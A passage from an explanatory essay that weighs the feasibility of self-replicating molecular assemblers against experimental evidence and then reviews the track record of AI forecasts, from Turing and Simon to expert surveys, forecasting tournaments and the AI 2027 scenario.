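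Replication needs more than one such sequence. The tools wear out or stay behind with the old machine, so the set has to be able to make each of its own tools. In 2008 Freitas and Merkle published a set of nine tools, made of carbon, hydrogen and germanium, that could in theory do this. According to Rintamaki, nobody has published experiments that directly follow it up. Their proposal is the most useful kind of answer to Smalley because it specifies the reactions, so experimenters can show that particular steps fail.

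The US National Research Council reviewed the wider argument in 2006 at the request of Congress. The relevant chapter of its report, *Molecular Self-Assembly*, likens Drexler's proposed systems to greatly miniaturised scanning probe microscopes, or to ribosomes redesigned to build in two or three dimensions. To make large objects, these systems would have to work very fast, with very few errors and nearly perfect energy efficiency.

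The committee found no mistake that ruled the idea out, and said that the technical arguments used accepted scientific knowledge. But nobody had demonstrated the key steps, and the tools to build such structures did not exist. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable once built, but not how to build it. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of space travel by rocket, which engineers later achieved, and to studies of space elevators, which depend on a hypothetical material and have never been built.

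The committee concluded that people could calculate the technology's range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency, but could not confidently predict them. Drexler welcomed this as an informed judgement from a competent committee. It was more favourable than Smalley's, but calculations that nobody can check against an experiment don't justify much confidence either way.

### What living cells prove

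A bacterium can take in simple molecules, build everything it needs and divide in as little as twenty minutes. Drexler compares this with birds, which proved that flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. Cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves, that heat doesn't make reliable assembly impossible, and that replication doesn't violate the law that disorder increases.

Cells don't prove that Drexler's machine would work. A ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, joins amino acids into a chain, which then folds by itself. It doesn't place atoms one by one in a rigid solid. Cells also use the random jostling that Drexler wants to resist, because it carries molecules around until they meet the right partner.

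Even a ribosome depends on a larger system to make its parts. The National Research Council's committee noted that a bacterial ribosome, which has about 55 proteins and several RNA molecules, can assemble itself in a test tube. But other ribosomes must first make those proteins, using instructions that enzymes have copied from DNA. Assembling a machine from finished parts is much easier than building a system that makes all the parts.

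The absence of dry nanomachines from nature is weak evidence against them. Some people ask why evolution never produced diamond gears if they work so well. The likely answer is that evolution can reach a design only through intermediate forms that survive and reproduce, which would also explain why it never made a car.

Researchers have also moved biological machinery away from its usual conditions. The committee describes enzymes that work at high temperatures and pressures, and a protein motor that engineers redesigned so that adding zinc stops it and removing the zinc restarts it. These results go slightly beyond what cells show is possible, but the machines are still made of soft materials.

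### What experimenters have built

Researchers have moved single atoms since about 1990, but the National Research Council's committee warned that some atoms are much easier to move than others. Metal atoms are relatively easy to place on smooth metal, but they attach weakly and stay in place only at very low temperatures. An assembler has to make strong bonds, in which atoms share electrons. The table lists early experiments described by the committee and by Rintamaki.

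| Year | What researchers did | How it relates to an assembler |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Arranged 35 xenon atoms on nickel at 4 degrees above absolute zero | Precise positions, very weak bonds |
| 1990s | Removed chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface | The pattern survives at room temperature, but the tool only removes atoms |
| 2000 | Carried out every step of a simple organic reaction with a microscope tip | Strong bonds, one small molecule |
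| 2003 | Picked up and put down single silicon atoms by mechanical force at 78 degrees above absolute zero | Strong bonds, on a single surface |
| 2004 | Put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in silicon | Strong bonds, after chemical preparation of the whole surface |

The 2003 experiment, by a Japanese group, comes closest to Drexler's idea because the researchers used force rather than electric current. It also weakens the claim that "sticky fingers" make such work impossible. Rintamaki sets out five milestones for the technology: mechanosynthesis of any kind, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler and a large object. He counts only mechanosynthesis as clearly achieved.

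The most recent detailed example comes from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States*, Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues (2025) describe training an AI to drag carbon monoxide molecules across copper with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope. The copper was at 9.7 degrees above absolute zero.

1. The microscope scans the surface, and an image-recognition program finds the molecules.
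2. Another program assigns a molecule to each target site, keeping the distances short.
3. The AI chooses the voltage, the current and the speed of the tip. It learned from earlier attempts, with a reward of 100 for reaching the target and at most 10 for getting closer.
4. The tip moves down close to the molecule and drags it, along a row of copper atoms where possible.
5. The microscope scans again to see where the molecule ended up.

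The finished pattern of 37 molecules made electrons in the copper behave much as they do in graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), a release from the US Department of Energy, reports that the work took about 900 moves over 25 hours, at roughly a minute per move. The release first describes the system as running without a human operator, but later reports that someone occasionally had to repair the tip. Narasimha and colleagues call the method semi-automated, and they had to retrain the AI when they changed the tip.

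That is about 24 moves and 40 minutes for each molecule. In an earlier trial, the AI counted a molecule as in place if it was within 0.3 nanometres of the target, slightly more than the distance between neighbouring copper atoms. An assembler would need to be several times more precise. Its mistakes could also be harder to correct, because a wrong bond inside a solid may be impossible to undo, whereas a molecule that slides to the wrong place on a flat surface can be pushed again.

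Other methods move far more atoms. Chemistry World's *Atomic manipulation enters the mesoscale as 40,000 atoms repositioned in single crystal* (2026) describes how researchers used an electron beam to create 40,000 defects at chosen places in a crystal. However, they altered an existing crystal, and building a billion-atom machine would require placing 25,000 times as many atoms.

### From a minute to a millionth of a second

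Drexler estimated that his replicator's parts would add up to fewer than 150 million atoms, and assumed a billion to be safe. He also assumed that it could process a million atoms per second, because some fast enzymes process almost that many molecules each second.

10⁹ atoms ÷ 10⁶ atoms per second = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

If each copy then starts copying itself, there would be more than 68 billion copies after ten hours, as long as the supplies last. At one placement a minute, the first copy alone would take a billion minutes, or about 1,900 years. At Oak Ridge's actual pace of 40 minutes per molecule, it would take about 77,000 years.

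More arms help only up to a point, because a replicator has to copy its arms too. Suppose that each arm contains *a* atoms and places *r* atoms per unit of time, and that the rest of the machine contains *m* atoms. With *n* arms,

copying time = (*m* + *na*) ÷ (*nr*).

This can't fall below *a* ÷ *r*, the time one arm needs to build another, however many arms the machine has. The table uses Drexler's million-atom arm.

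| Time per placement | One arm copies a billion atoms | Limit with any number of arms |
|---|---|---|
| A millionth of a second | 17 minutes | 1 second |
| 1 minute | 1,900 years | 1.9 years |
| 40 minutes | 77,000 years | 77 years |

A cell gets around this with ribosomes, which are fast for their size. A bacterial ribosome contains about 7,500 amino acids and can join up to 20 a second. At that rate, it can make as much protein as it contains in about six minutes.

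Drexler's speed is sixty million times the Oak Ridge rate, but his device would be much smaller and would not have to search for molecules. His arm is about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, and he calculated that it could swing back and forth about fifty million times as fast. A million movements a second would be slow for such an arm. A scanning microscope is large and slow by comparison, and the Oak Ridge system also has to scan the surface to find each molecule. In Drexler's assembler, a conveyor would deliver each molecule to a known position.

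The low speed of today's microscopes is therefore poor evidence of how fast small machines could work. But at that speed, nobody can build the first assembler by placing a billion atoms with one microscope. Builders would need to start with a much smaller machine, use many microscopes together, or make large parts in bulk through chemistry.

Heat sets a more basic limit. Drexler imagined a sheet of assemblers building a solid slab layer by layer. If each arm placed a million atoms per second, a slab a metre thick would take over a year. If faster arms built it in a day, the waste heat from each square metre could cook hundreds of steaks at once and might damage the machinery. He proposed making small blocks first and then joining them into larger ones, as builders use bricks instead of gluing grains of sand together.

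### The softer route

DNA origami builds tiny structures without placing atoms one at a time. In the original version, which Paul Rothemund published in 2006, a researcher mixes one long strand of DNA with about 200 short strands, each designed to stick to particular stretches of the long one. As the heated mixture cools, the short strands pull the long one into a planned shape about 100 nanometres across, and one tube produces billions of copies.

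In the same year, Drexler wrote that researchers could design and make million-atom DNA structures within a working day. A microscope placing one atom a minute would need nearly two years to build one such structure. He proposed using DNA as a frame, with engineered proteins attached at chosen points and stiffer or electrically active components attached to the proteins. This is close to the approach Jones prefers, at least in its early stages. The two disagree mainly about whether such soft machinery would lead to stiff, dry machinery.

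DNA is floppy, works in water and usually positions an attached part only to within a few nanometres, so it can't do an assembler's work by itself. An ordinary DNA structure also doesn't copy itself, because people or enzymes have to make the strands.

Errors limit the size of what self-assembly can build. The National Research Council's committee explained that simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes, so the share of good products falls towards zero as the number of parts grows. Cooling the mixture more gently or using more distinctive parts can help, but assembly becomes unacceptably slow if the temperature is too low. A complex machine would need sorting and checking between rounds of assembly.

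### What each objection rules out

| Objection | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fat fingers | A hand with a finger for every nearby atom | A thin tool working on a solid |
| Sticky fingers | A tool that binds its load more strongly than the workpiece does | Tools with a weaker grip |
| Thermal motion | Floppy arms and very tight fits | Stiff arms, or soft machines that use the motion |
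| Surface forces | Exposed gears in blood or dirt | Sealed machinery |
| Diamond turning to graphite | Small diamond parts with bare surfaces | Capped diamond and other materials |
| Assembly errors | Very complex machines made by simple self-assembly | Assembly with checks between stages |
| Slow placement | Building the first assembler atom by atom with one microscope | Faster, smaller arms and parts made in bulk |
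| Missing reactions | Nothing so far | Whether any set of dry tools can make itself |

Most of these objections rule out particular designs, and slow placement would mainly cause delay. None rules out self-replicating nanotechnology as a whole, and no sound objection could, because living cells already replicate themselves using molecular machinery. But the existence of cells doesn't show that the dry, programmable kind is possible.

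The possibility that the necessary reactions don't exist is the one objection that could still rule out all dry assemblers. For now it is only a reason to expect delay, because chemists have tested so few of the proposed steps. To justify a forecast of "never", someone would have to show that no set of tools, in any suitable material, can build all its own members with few enough errors. A proof that broad is hard to imagine, so individual experiments will probably strengthen or weaken the objection gradually. Building a small three-dimensional solid with every bond in its planned place would weaken it considerably, and using one tool to build another working tool would weaken it much more.

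## How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

Forecasts of human-level AI whose dates have clearly passed were all too early. Short-range forecasts have been more accurate, and in recent years forecasters have underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it.

### Dates that have passed

The mathematician Alan Turing made one of the first dated predictions in 1950. He thought that in about fifty years computers would imitate people well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the two apart after five minutes of typed conversation. No program managed this by 2000, but language models did in the 2020s. Turing assumed that the computer would need about a billion bits of storage, or roughly 120 megabytes. Ordinary computers had more than that by 2000, so he was right about the hardware, but people took longer than he expected to learn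 how to program it for this task.

In a 1957 speech, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and in 1996 a program proved a conjecture in algebra that had been open for about sixty years. Simon was about thirty years too early on both. He also expected that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs, but the second alternative is too vague to score fairly.

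In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do", which is close to the modern definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). That deadline passed in 1985, and machines still can't do all human work. Slow adoption by employers doesn't explain the miss, because Simon's forecast was about what machines could do.

I. J. Good's forecast of the same year was more careful. He said only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to appear in the twentieth century. None did, but this counts against him less than Simon's failed forecast counts against Simon.

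The most quoted failed forecast may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". Minsky said he had been misquoted. In a 1967 book he had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. That forecast was also too early, but by decades less than a forecast of 1978.

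The 1972 poll that Donald Michie published is better evidence of what the field believed, because it wasn't limited to the most quotable people. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala, supports reading the poll's figures as numbers of people. Of the 63 people the post lists, 17 answered 20 years or less, 20 answered 50 years and 26 answered more than 50.

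The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. The 37 people who answered 50 years or less were too early, although the 20 of them who chose 50 may turn out to be off by only a few years. The other 26 could still be right.

Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that this median was further away than those in almost all later surveys, which were mostly thirty to forty years ahead. The respondents had only five options, so some who expected AI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Still, there were 63 of them, and the collection she compared them with has only 11 other predictions from before 1980. Simon was not typical of his field by 1972 and may not have been in 1965.

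In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) gave no year of his own, so his forecast can't be checked. He wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, so people could only collect samples of opinion. He listed seven abilities that a primitive "working model" of an intelligent system would need, such as making plans and recovering from failed ones, and thought complete models were "not very far off".

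### Things computers would never do

Sceptics have made bad predictions too. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it also had general intelligence. In 1997 Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Soon afterwards, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016.

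In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task too complicated to write rules for. They may have been right about the rules, but engineers trained cars to make the turn instead. Only six years later, Google announced that its self-driving cars had covered long distances on public roads, with people on board to take over if needed.

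Hubert Dreyfus's best-known failure is less clear-cut. In 1965 he reported that a ten-year-old had beaten a chess program, and many people took him to mean that computers would never play well. Two years later the MIT program MacHack beat him. Dreyfus maintained that he had only described the programs of the time. That is a fair defence if readers judge him by what he wrote, as they should judge Minsky.

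Hofstadter and Simon both assumed that a skill which goes with general intelligence in people would also go with it in machines, but they made opposite predictions. Simon concluded from early programs that proved simple theorems that machines would soon do all human work. Hofstadter concluded that championship chess was far away because general intelligence was. People who infer the date of superintelligence from a model's exam scores risk the same mistake.

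### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

To avoid picking failures selectively, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950 in their paper *How We're Predicting AI*. Two researchers had compiled the database by searching the literature. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something near it.

Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year. He used the middle of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50 per cent chance, or the median answer from a group. If a forecaster gave a date only for a superintelligent or partly intelligent machine, he used that date unchanged. He had to judge what phrases such as "within thirty years" meant.

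These choices can shift a date by decades. Under the midpoint rule, "within about 100 years" could become 50 years while "in about 100 years" stays at 100, even though both speakers may have meant the same thing.

Armstrong and Sotala reported four results.

- Predictions disagreed widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common.
- Many forecasters put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. These were 21 of the 62 predictions labelled as expert (34 per cent) and 13 of the 33 others (39 per cent).
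- Experts' predictions looked almost the same as everyone else's.
- The 15 predictions that had already failed had been about as far ahead as the rest.

Armstrong and Sotala had expected experts to do badly. Research on expertise suggests that people become good at judgements they make often and get quick feedback on, such as forecasting tomorrow's weather. Someone who predicts human-level AI gets no feedback for decades. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished work that takes mostly effort and money from work that needs a new insight. Project managers can estimate the first kind fairly well, but hardly anyone can date the second. Anyone who bases a forecast of AI on faster computers is assuming it is the first kind, and has to show that no new insight is needed.

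The comparison between experts and others was based on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong had used a column recording how each person reached their prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". This could mean an expert relying on intuition or an outsider relying on experts. The comparison also counted experts who used a model or an argument as non-experts.

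As a result, some people were in both groups. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* lists Good, Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber. The "experts" included the journalist who interviewed Minsky for *Life* but not the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding about what the data meant. He added that Grace could find it only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

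Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by what each forecaster did.

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version with 65 predictions instead of 95, also shows a difference between the groups. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. Most of the predicted dates have not arrived, so the difference doesn't show which group is more accurate. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to choose to work on it.

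After the correction, the predictions still disagree widely and still cluster, although the cluster is weak among ordinary AI researchers and Armstrong called the data very sparse. The failed predictions also still resemble the others, but this means little. A prediction could fail by 2012 only if its predicted date was before 2012, so few of the failed predictions could have been long-range ones.

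The cleaned data also partly support the joke that AI is always twenty years away. AI Impacts found similar waits in predictions made before and after 2000, with a median of about 30 years. The six earliest predictions, all from before 1980, were exceptions because each gave a wait shorter than the median. This would happen by chance 1 time in 64.

Public predictions may also differ from what most experts think. In the same analysis, people who volunteered predictions in public gave dates roughly a decade earlier than similar people who answered surveys. People with exciting predictions are probably more likely to announce them, so a history of AI based on famous quotations will make the field look more optimistic than it was.

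### Do forecasters expect AI just before they die?

In 2007 Kevin Kelly proposed what he called the Maes-Garreau law, that people predict a wonderful technology will arrive at the last moment they could still benefit from it. He based it partly on a story about Pattie Maes of MIT. She had collected public predictions of when people would upload their minds into computers, and found that the dates matched the forecasters' seventieth birthdays. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that nobody kept her data.

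The law does not fit forecasts of human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates were spread evenly over the sixty years around each expected death, 17 per cent would fall in that window.

AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between people's age and how long they expected to wait for AI. If people tended to predict that AI would arrive near the end of their own lives, the correlation would be strongly negative, because a seventy-year-old would expect AI much sooner than a thirty-year-old.

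As Michael Shermer complained, many people expect AI within their lifetimes. But anyone in early middle age who forecasts AI in twenty years expects to live to see it, whatever their reasons. Wishful thinking may influence forecasts of uploading more than forecasts of AI, because uploading might save the forecaster from death and AI would not necessarily do so.

### Kurzweil's dated predictions

Kurzweil has made far more checkable predictions than most forecasters. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he described the world of 2009, 2019 and later years in detail. He graded the 2009 predictions himself and counted 127 of 147 (86 per cent) as correct or nearly so.

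Independent graders were less generous. Armstrong divided the predictions for 2009 into separate statements and asked volunteers to judge them. They judged roughly as many right as wrong, which he thought was a good result for forecasts made ten years ahead. He did the same with 105 statements for 2019, and the volunteers judged more than half of them clearly false.

Kurzweil typically erred by expecting people to adopt a technology sooner than they did. For example, he wrote that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to a computer. Speech recognition became good, but most people still type. The grades therefore partly measure how well he understood what people want, which matters less for a forecast of what machines will be able to do. But they also show that he was less reliable at twenty years than at ten, and he forecast human-level AI thirty years ahead, for 2029.

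### Milestones from the surveys of researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace surveyed AI researchers about when 32 narrower tasks would become feasible. A researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities scored their answers in February 2023, in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*. He counted a task as achieved only if AI had publicly done it. He allowed a year for a laboratory to build a system once it became feasible, so he used the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey.

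He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the tasks, and by his estimate the median forecasts implied about 9. He also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of accuracy:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability that a forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect forecasts score 0, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. To see whether the researchers had a consistent bias, he also scored altered versions of their forecasts.

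| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| As given | 0.21 |
| Every wait 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| Every wait 1.5 times as short | 0.29 |
| Dates shuffled among the tasks | 0.31 |

The researchers did slightly better than someone who always answers 50 per cent, and shifting all their dates earlier or later would have made them less accurate. They also had some idea which tasks would come first. AI progressed faster than they expected at writing text and code, and more slowly at games and robotics. The median respondent gave a 90 per cent chance that AI could beat people at Angry Birds by 2022. Nobody had demonstrated this by then, probably because no leading laboratory had seriously tried.

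The result depends on several judgments that could have gone either way. Readers disputed whether AI could write a good school essay and whether it had beaten the best StarCraft players, and the author changed two verdicts after comments. He thought the true number of achieved tasks could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

The forecasts also looked more accurate because of when they were scored. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would match the best students in the Putnam, a very hard American mathematics competition, by 2051. In 2025, 26 years before that date, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90.

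Respondents to later surveys also seem to have underestimated AI progress. One reader noticed that in 2022 they predicted AI was about five years away from doing several tasks that ChatGPT could do a few months later. The author agreed that many of the 2022 forecasts looked bad, since respondents were still giving future dates for tasks he thought AI could already do.

In the 2023 survey, researchers gave at least even odds that AI would be able to download and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028. By the end of 2025, AI systems were scoring above human experts on a set of research problems that included fine-tuning a language model. This suggests that AI reached the milestone early, but reaching it before an even-odds date doesn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong.

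### The mathematics olympiad

The clearest underestimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Superforecasters and specialists exchanged arguments for months and answered questions on AI and other subjects. The institute scored the questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

Participants had forecast the best AI scores on three tests: competition mathematics (MATH), multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects (MMLU) and questions about long passages (QuALITY). They had also estimated when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. Experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind achieved gold-medal scores in July 2025. The table shows the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

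| Question | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters' median date for the gold medal was 2035, and the specialists' was 2030. Superforecasters earned their name on questions about elections, wars and economies, where it is usually right to assume that little will change. That habit seems to have made their AI forecasts less accurate. But four questions is a small sample, and the answers are closely related, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve would probably miss all four.

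### One year ahead

Forecasters did better over a single year. For Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, 421 people estimated where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Their median forecasts were nearly exact on two of five benchmarks. They were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and about 13 points too low on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use.

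The forecasts were too high on only one benchmark, the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and flaws in the test may partly explain the error. OpenAI's audit found serious flaws in about 82 of the test's 500 problems. If each flaw led the test to reject correct answers, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent, below the median forecast of 88.

The forecasters were much less accurate about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the right starting figure.

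They also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' biological and chemical risk to "high" that year, and OpenAI did so. Many had doubted that AI could invent new kinds of threat, but under OpenAI's rule a model could also be rated "high" if it could substantially help beginners.

These forecasters were already unusually optimistic about AI. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and they still underestimated the growth in revenue. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2 per cent when the true figure was about 0.6 per cent.

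Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, has continued to make one-year forecasts. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50 per cent time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be about 24 hours, one of the forecasts she soon found too conservative. She also predicted that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), by August she thought that forecast had been wrong, but when she checked, she found the case more ambiguous.

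### The first year of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is easier to check than most forecasts because it gives figures for each stage. AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, published the first check in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The group estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 it raised the estimate to about 75 per cent.

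The pace gives a simple way to adjust the scenario's dates.

adjusted wait = original wait ÷ pace

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, this would happen between about 32 and 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75 per cent, it would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. The authors expected somewhat later dates than these because they thought growth in computing and staff would slow.

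*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* averages by category because its authors care more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies have. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions concerned computing, and counting every prediction equally in the first check would have given a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The authors deserve credit for choosing the method that made their scenario look worse.

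One low grade may be too harsh. The scenario assumed that AI was already speeding up programmers in early 2025, but a METR trial published later that year found that experienced programmers were slower with AI tools. AI Futures Project says the scenario therefore overestimated the speedup at the start, so real progress during the year counted for little in the grade.

The authors judged most of the scenario's unmeasured predictions to be on pace. They thought they had been broadly right to expect useful but unreliable coding agents. They had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead looked more like zero to two months. These verdicts deserve less trust than the measured figures, since Kurzweil's high marks for himself show how generously forecasters can grade their own vague predictions.

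The group moved its own dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026, as Lifland and colleagues explained in August.

### Forecasts and outcomes

The table lists the main forecasts in order. "Too much" means the forecaster expected more of AI by the given date than it achieved, and "too little" means the forecaster expected less.

| Made in | Forecast | Outcome | Expected of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
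| 1950 | Turing: successful imitation of a person by about 2000 | 2020s | Too much |
| 1957 | Simon: computer chess champion by 1967 | 1997 | Too much |
| 1965 | Simon: machines capable of any human work by 1985 | Not yet | Too much |
| 1965 | Good: ultraintelligent machine by 2000, more likely than not | Not by 2000 | Too much |
| 1972 | Michie's poll, middle answer: human-level AI by 2022 | Not by 2022 | Too much |
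| 1979 | Hofstadter: no unbeatable program that only plays chess | Deep Blue, 1997 | Too little |
| 1997 | Hut: perhaps a century or more until computers win at Go | 2016 | Too little |
| 2016 | AI researchers: about 9 of 32 tasks by early 2023 | 10 | About right |
| 2016 | AI researchers: even odds of matching the best Putnam students by 2051 | 2025, by DeepSeek's account | Too little |
| 2022 | Superforecasters: 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | Happened | Too little |
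| 2022 | AI specialists: 8.6% chance of the same | Happened | Too little |
| About the start of 2025 | RE-Bench (AI research problems): 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| About the start of 2025 | FrontierMath: 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| About the start of 2025 | SWE-bench Verified: 88% | 80.9% | Too much |
| About the start of 2025 | Cybench: 62% | 82% | Too little |
| About the start of 2025 | OSWorld: 60% | 72.6% | Too little |
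| About the start of 2025 | Revenue of three AI companies: $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too little |
| 2025 | *AI 2027*: its own pace | 65%, later 75% | Too much |

### Why surprising test scores don't rule out late dates

A person can expect superintelligence to arrive late for reasons unrelated to test scores. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a cofounder of the company Mechanize. Their forecasts for AGI differ by decades, largely because they disagree about how much benchmarks reveal. Erdil doesn't expect high scores to translate quickly into the ability to do whole jobs, so such scores don't count against his view.

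The 2025 survey supports this. People who expected HLMI by 2030 gave somewhat higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

How much a surprising result should change a forecast depends on how much more likely the result was if early dates are right than if they are wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence by 2035 a 30 per cent chance, and then an AI wins olympiad gold. The forecaster should raise that chance only if the win was more likely in a world where superintelligence arrives by 2035 than in one where it doesn't.

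- If gold by 2025 had a 20 per cent chance in a world where superintelligence comes by 2035 and a 5 per cent chance otherwise, the forecaster should move from 30 to 63 per cent.
- If the chances were 20 and 15 per cent, they should move only to 36 per cent.

Superforecasters who gave late dates because they expected slow progress in mathematics should therefore make their dates much earlier. Those who always expected mathematics to be among the easier things to automate have less reason to change theirs. Sceptics can misuse this defence by deciding only after each success that the test never mattered. They can avoid that by saying in advance which achievements would change their minds.

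Revenue is harder to dismiss than a benchmark score, because customers pay only for what they find useful. Predictions that models would impress people without being worth much have been wrong so far. But a company can sell a lot of programming help without being close to building a machine that surpasses experts in every field.

### Why past over-optimism doesn't rule out early dates

The list of expired forecasts is biased, because only early dates can have expired. Suppose AGI will arrive in 2040, and that in 1980 a large group gave dates spread evenly from 1990 to 2090. Their median would be exactly right, yet by 2026, 36 per cent of them would have been proved too early and none too late. The group would look too optimistic until AGI arrived, even though its forecasts were unbiased.

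The long run of failures is still some evidence. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, using nothing but the number of attempts. If *N* years have passed without success, the chance of success within the next *n* years is

*n* ÷ (*N* + *n* + 1).

Seventy years have passed since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 without human-level AI. From that record alone, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1.4 per cent chance of it in the next year and 12 per cent in the next ten. Anyone who gives 2027 much more than 1 or 2 per cent therefore needs evidence beyond the history of failed dates. There is some, which the rule leaves out. Computers are now vastly more powerful than Herbert Simon's, and programs already do many things that he only predicted.

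In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for AI fell by 27 years between 2016 and 2024, so the old joke that AI is always twenty years away also fits the newest forecasts badly. Some laboratory leaders now forecast a wait of about a year, so people will soon be able to check their predictions.

Simon's errors give a rough idea of how wrong such a forecaster might be. He allowed ten years for a computer to become chess champion, and it took forty, four times as long. If someone who expects superintelligence in two years is wrong by the same factor, it will arrive in eight, around 2034. Simon also allowed twenty years for machines to become able to do all human work. After 61 years they still can't, so the factor for that forecast is not yet known.
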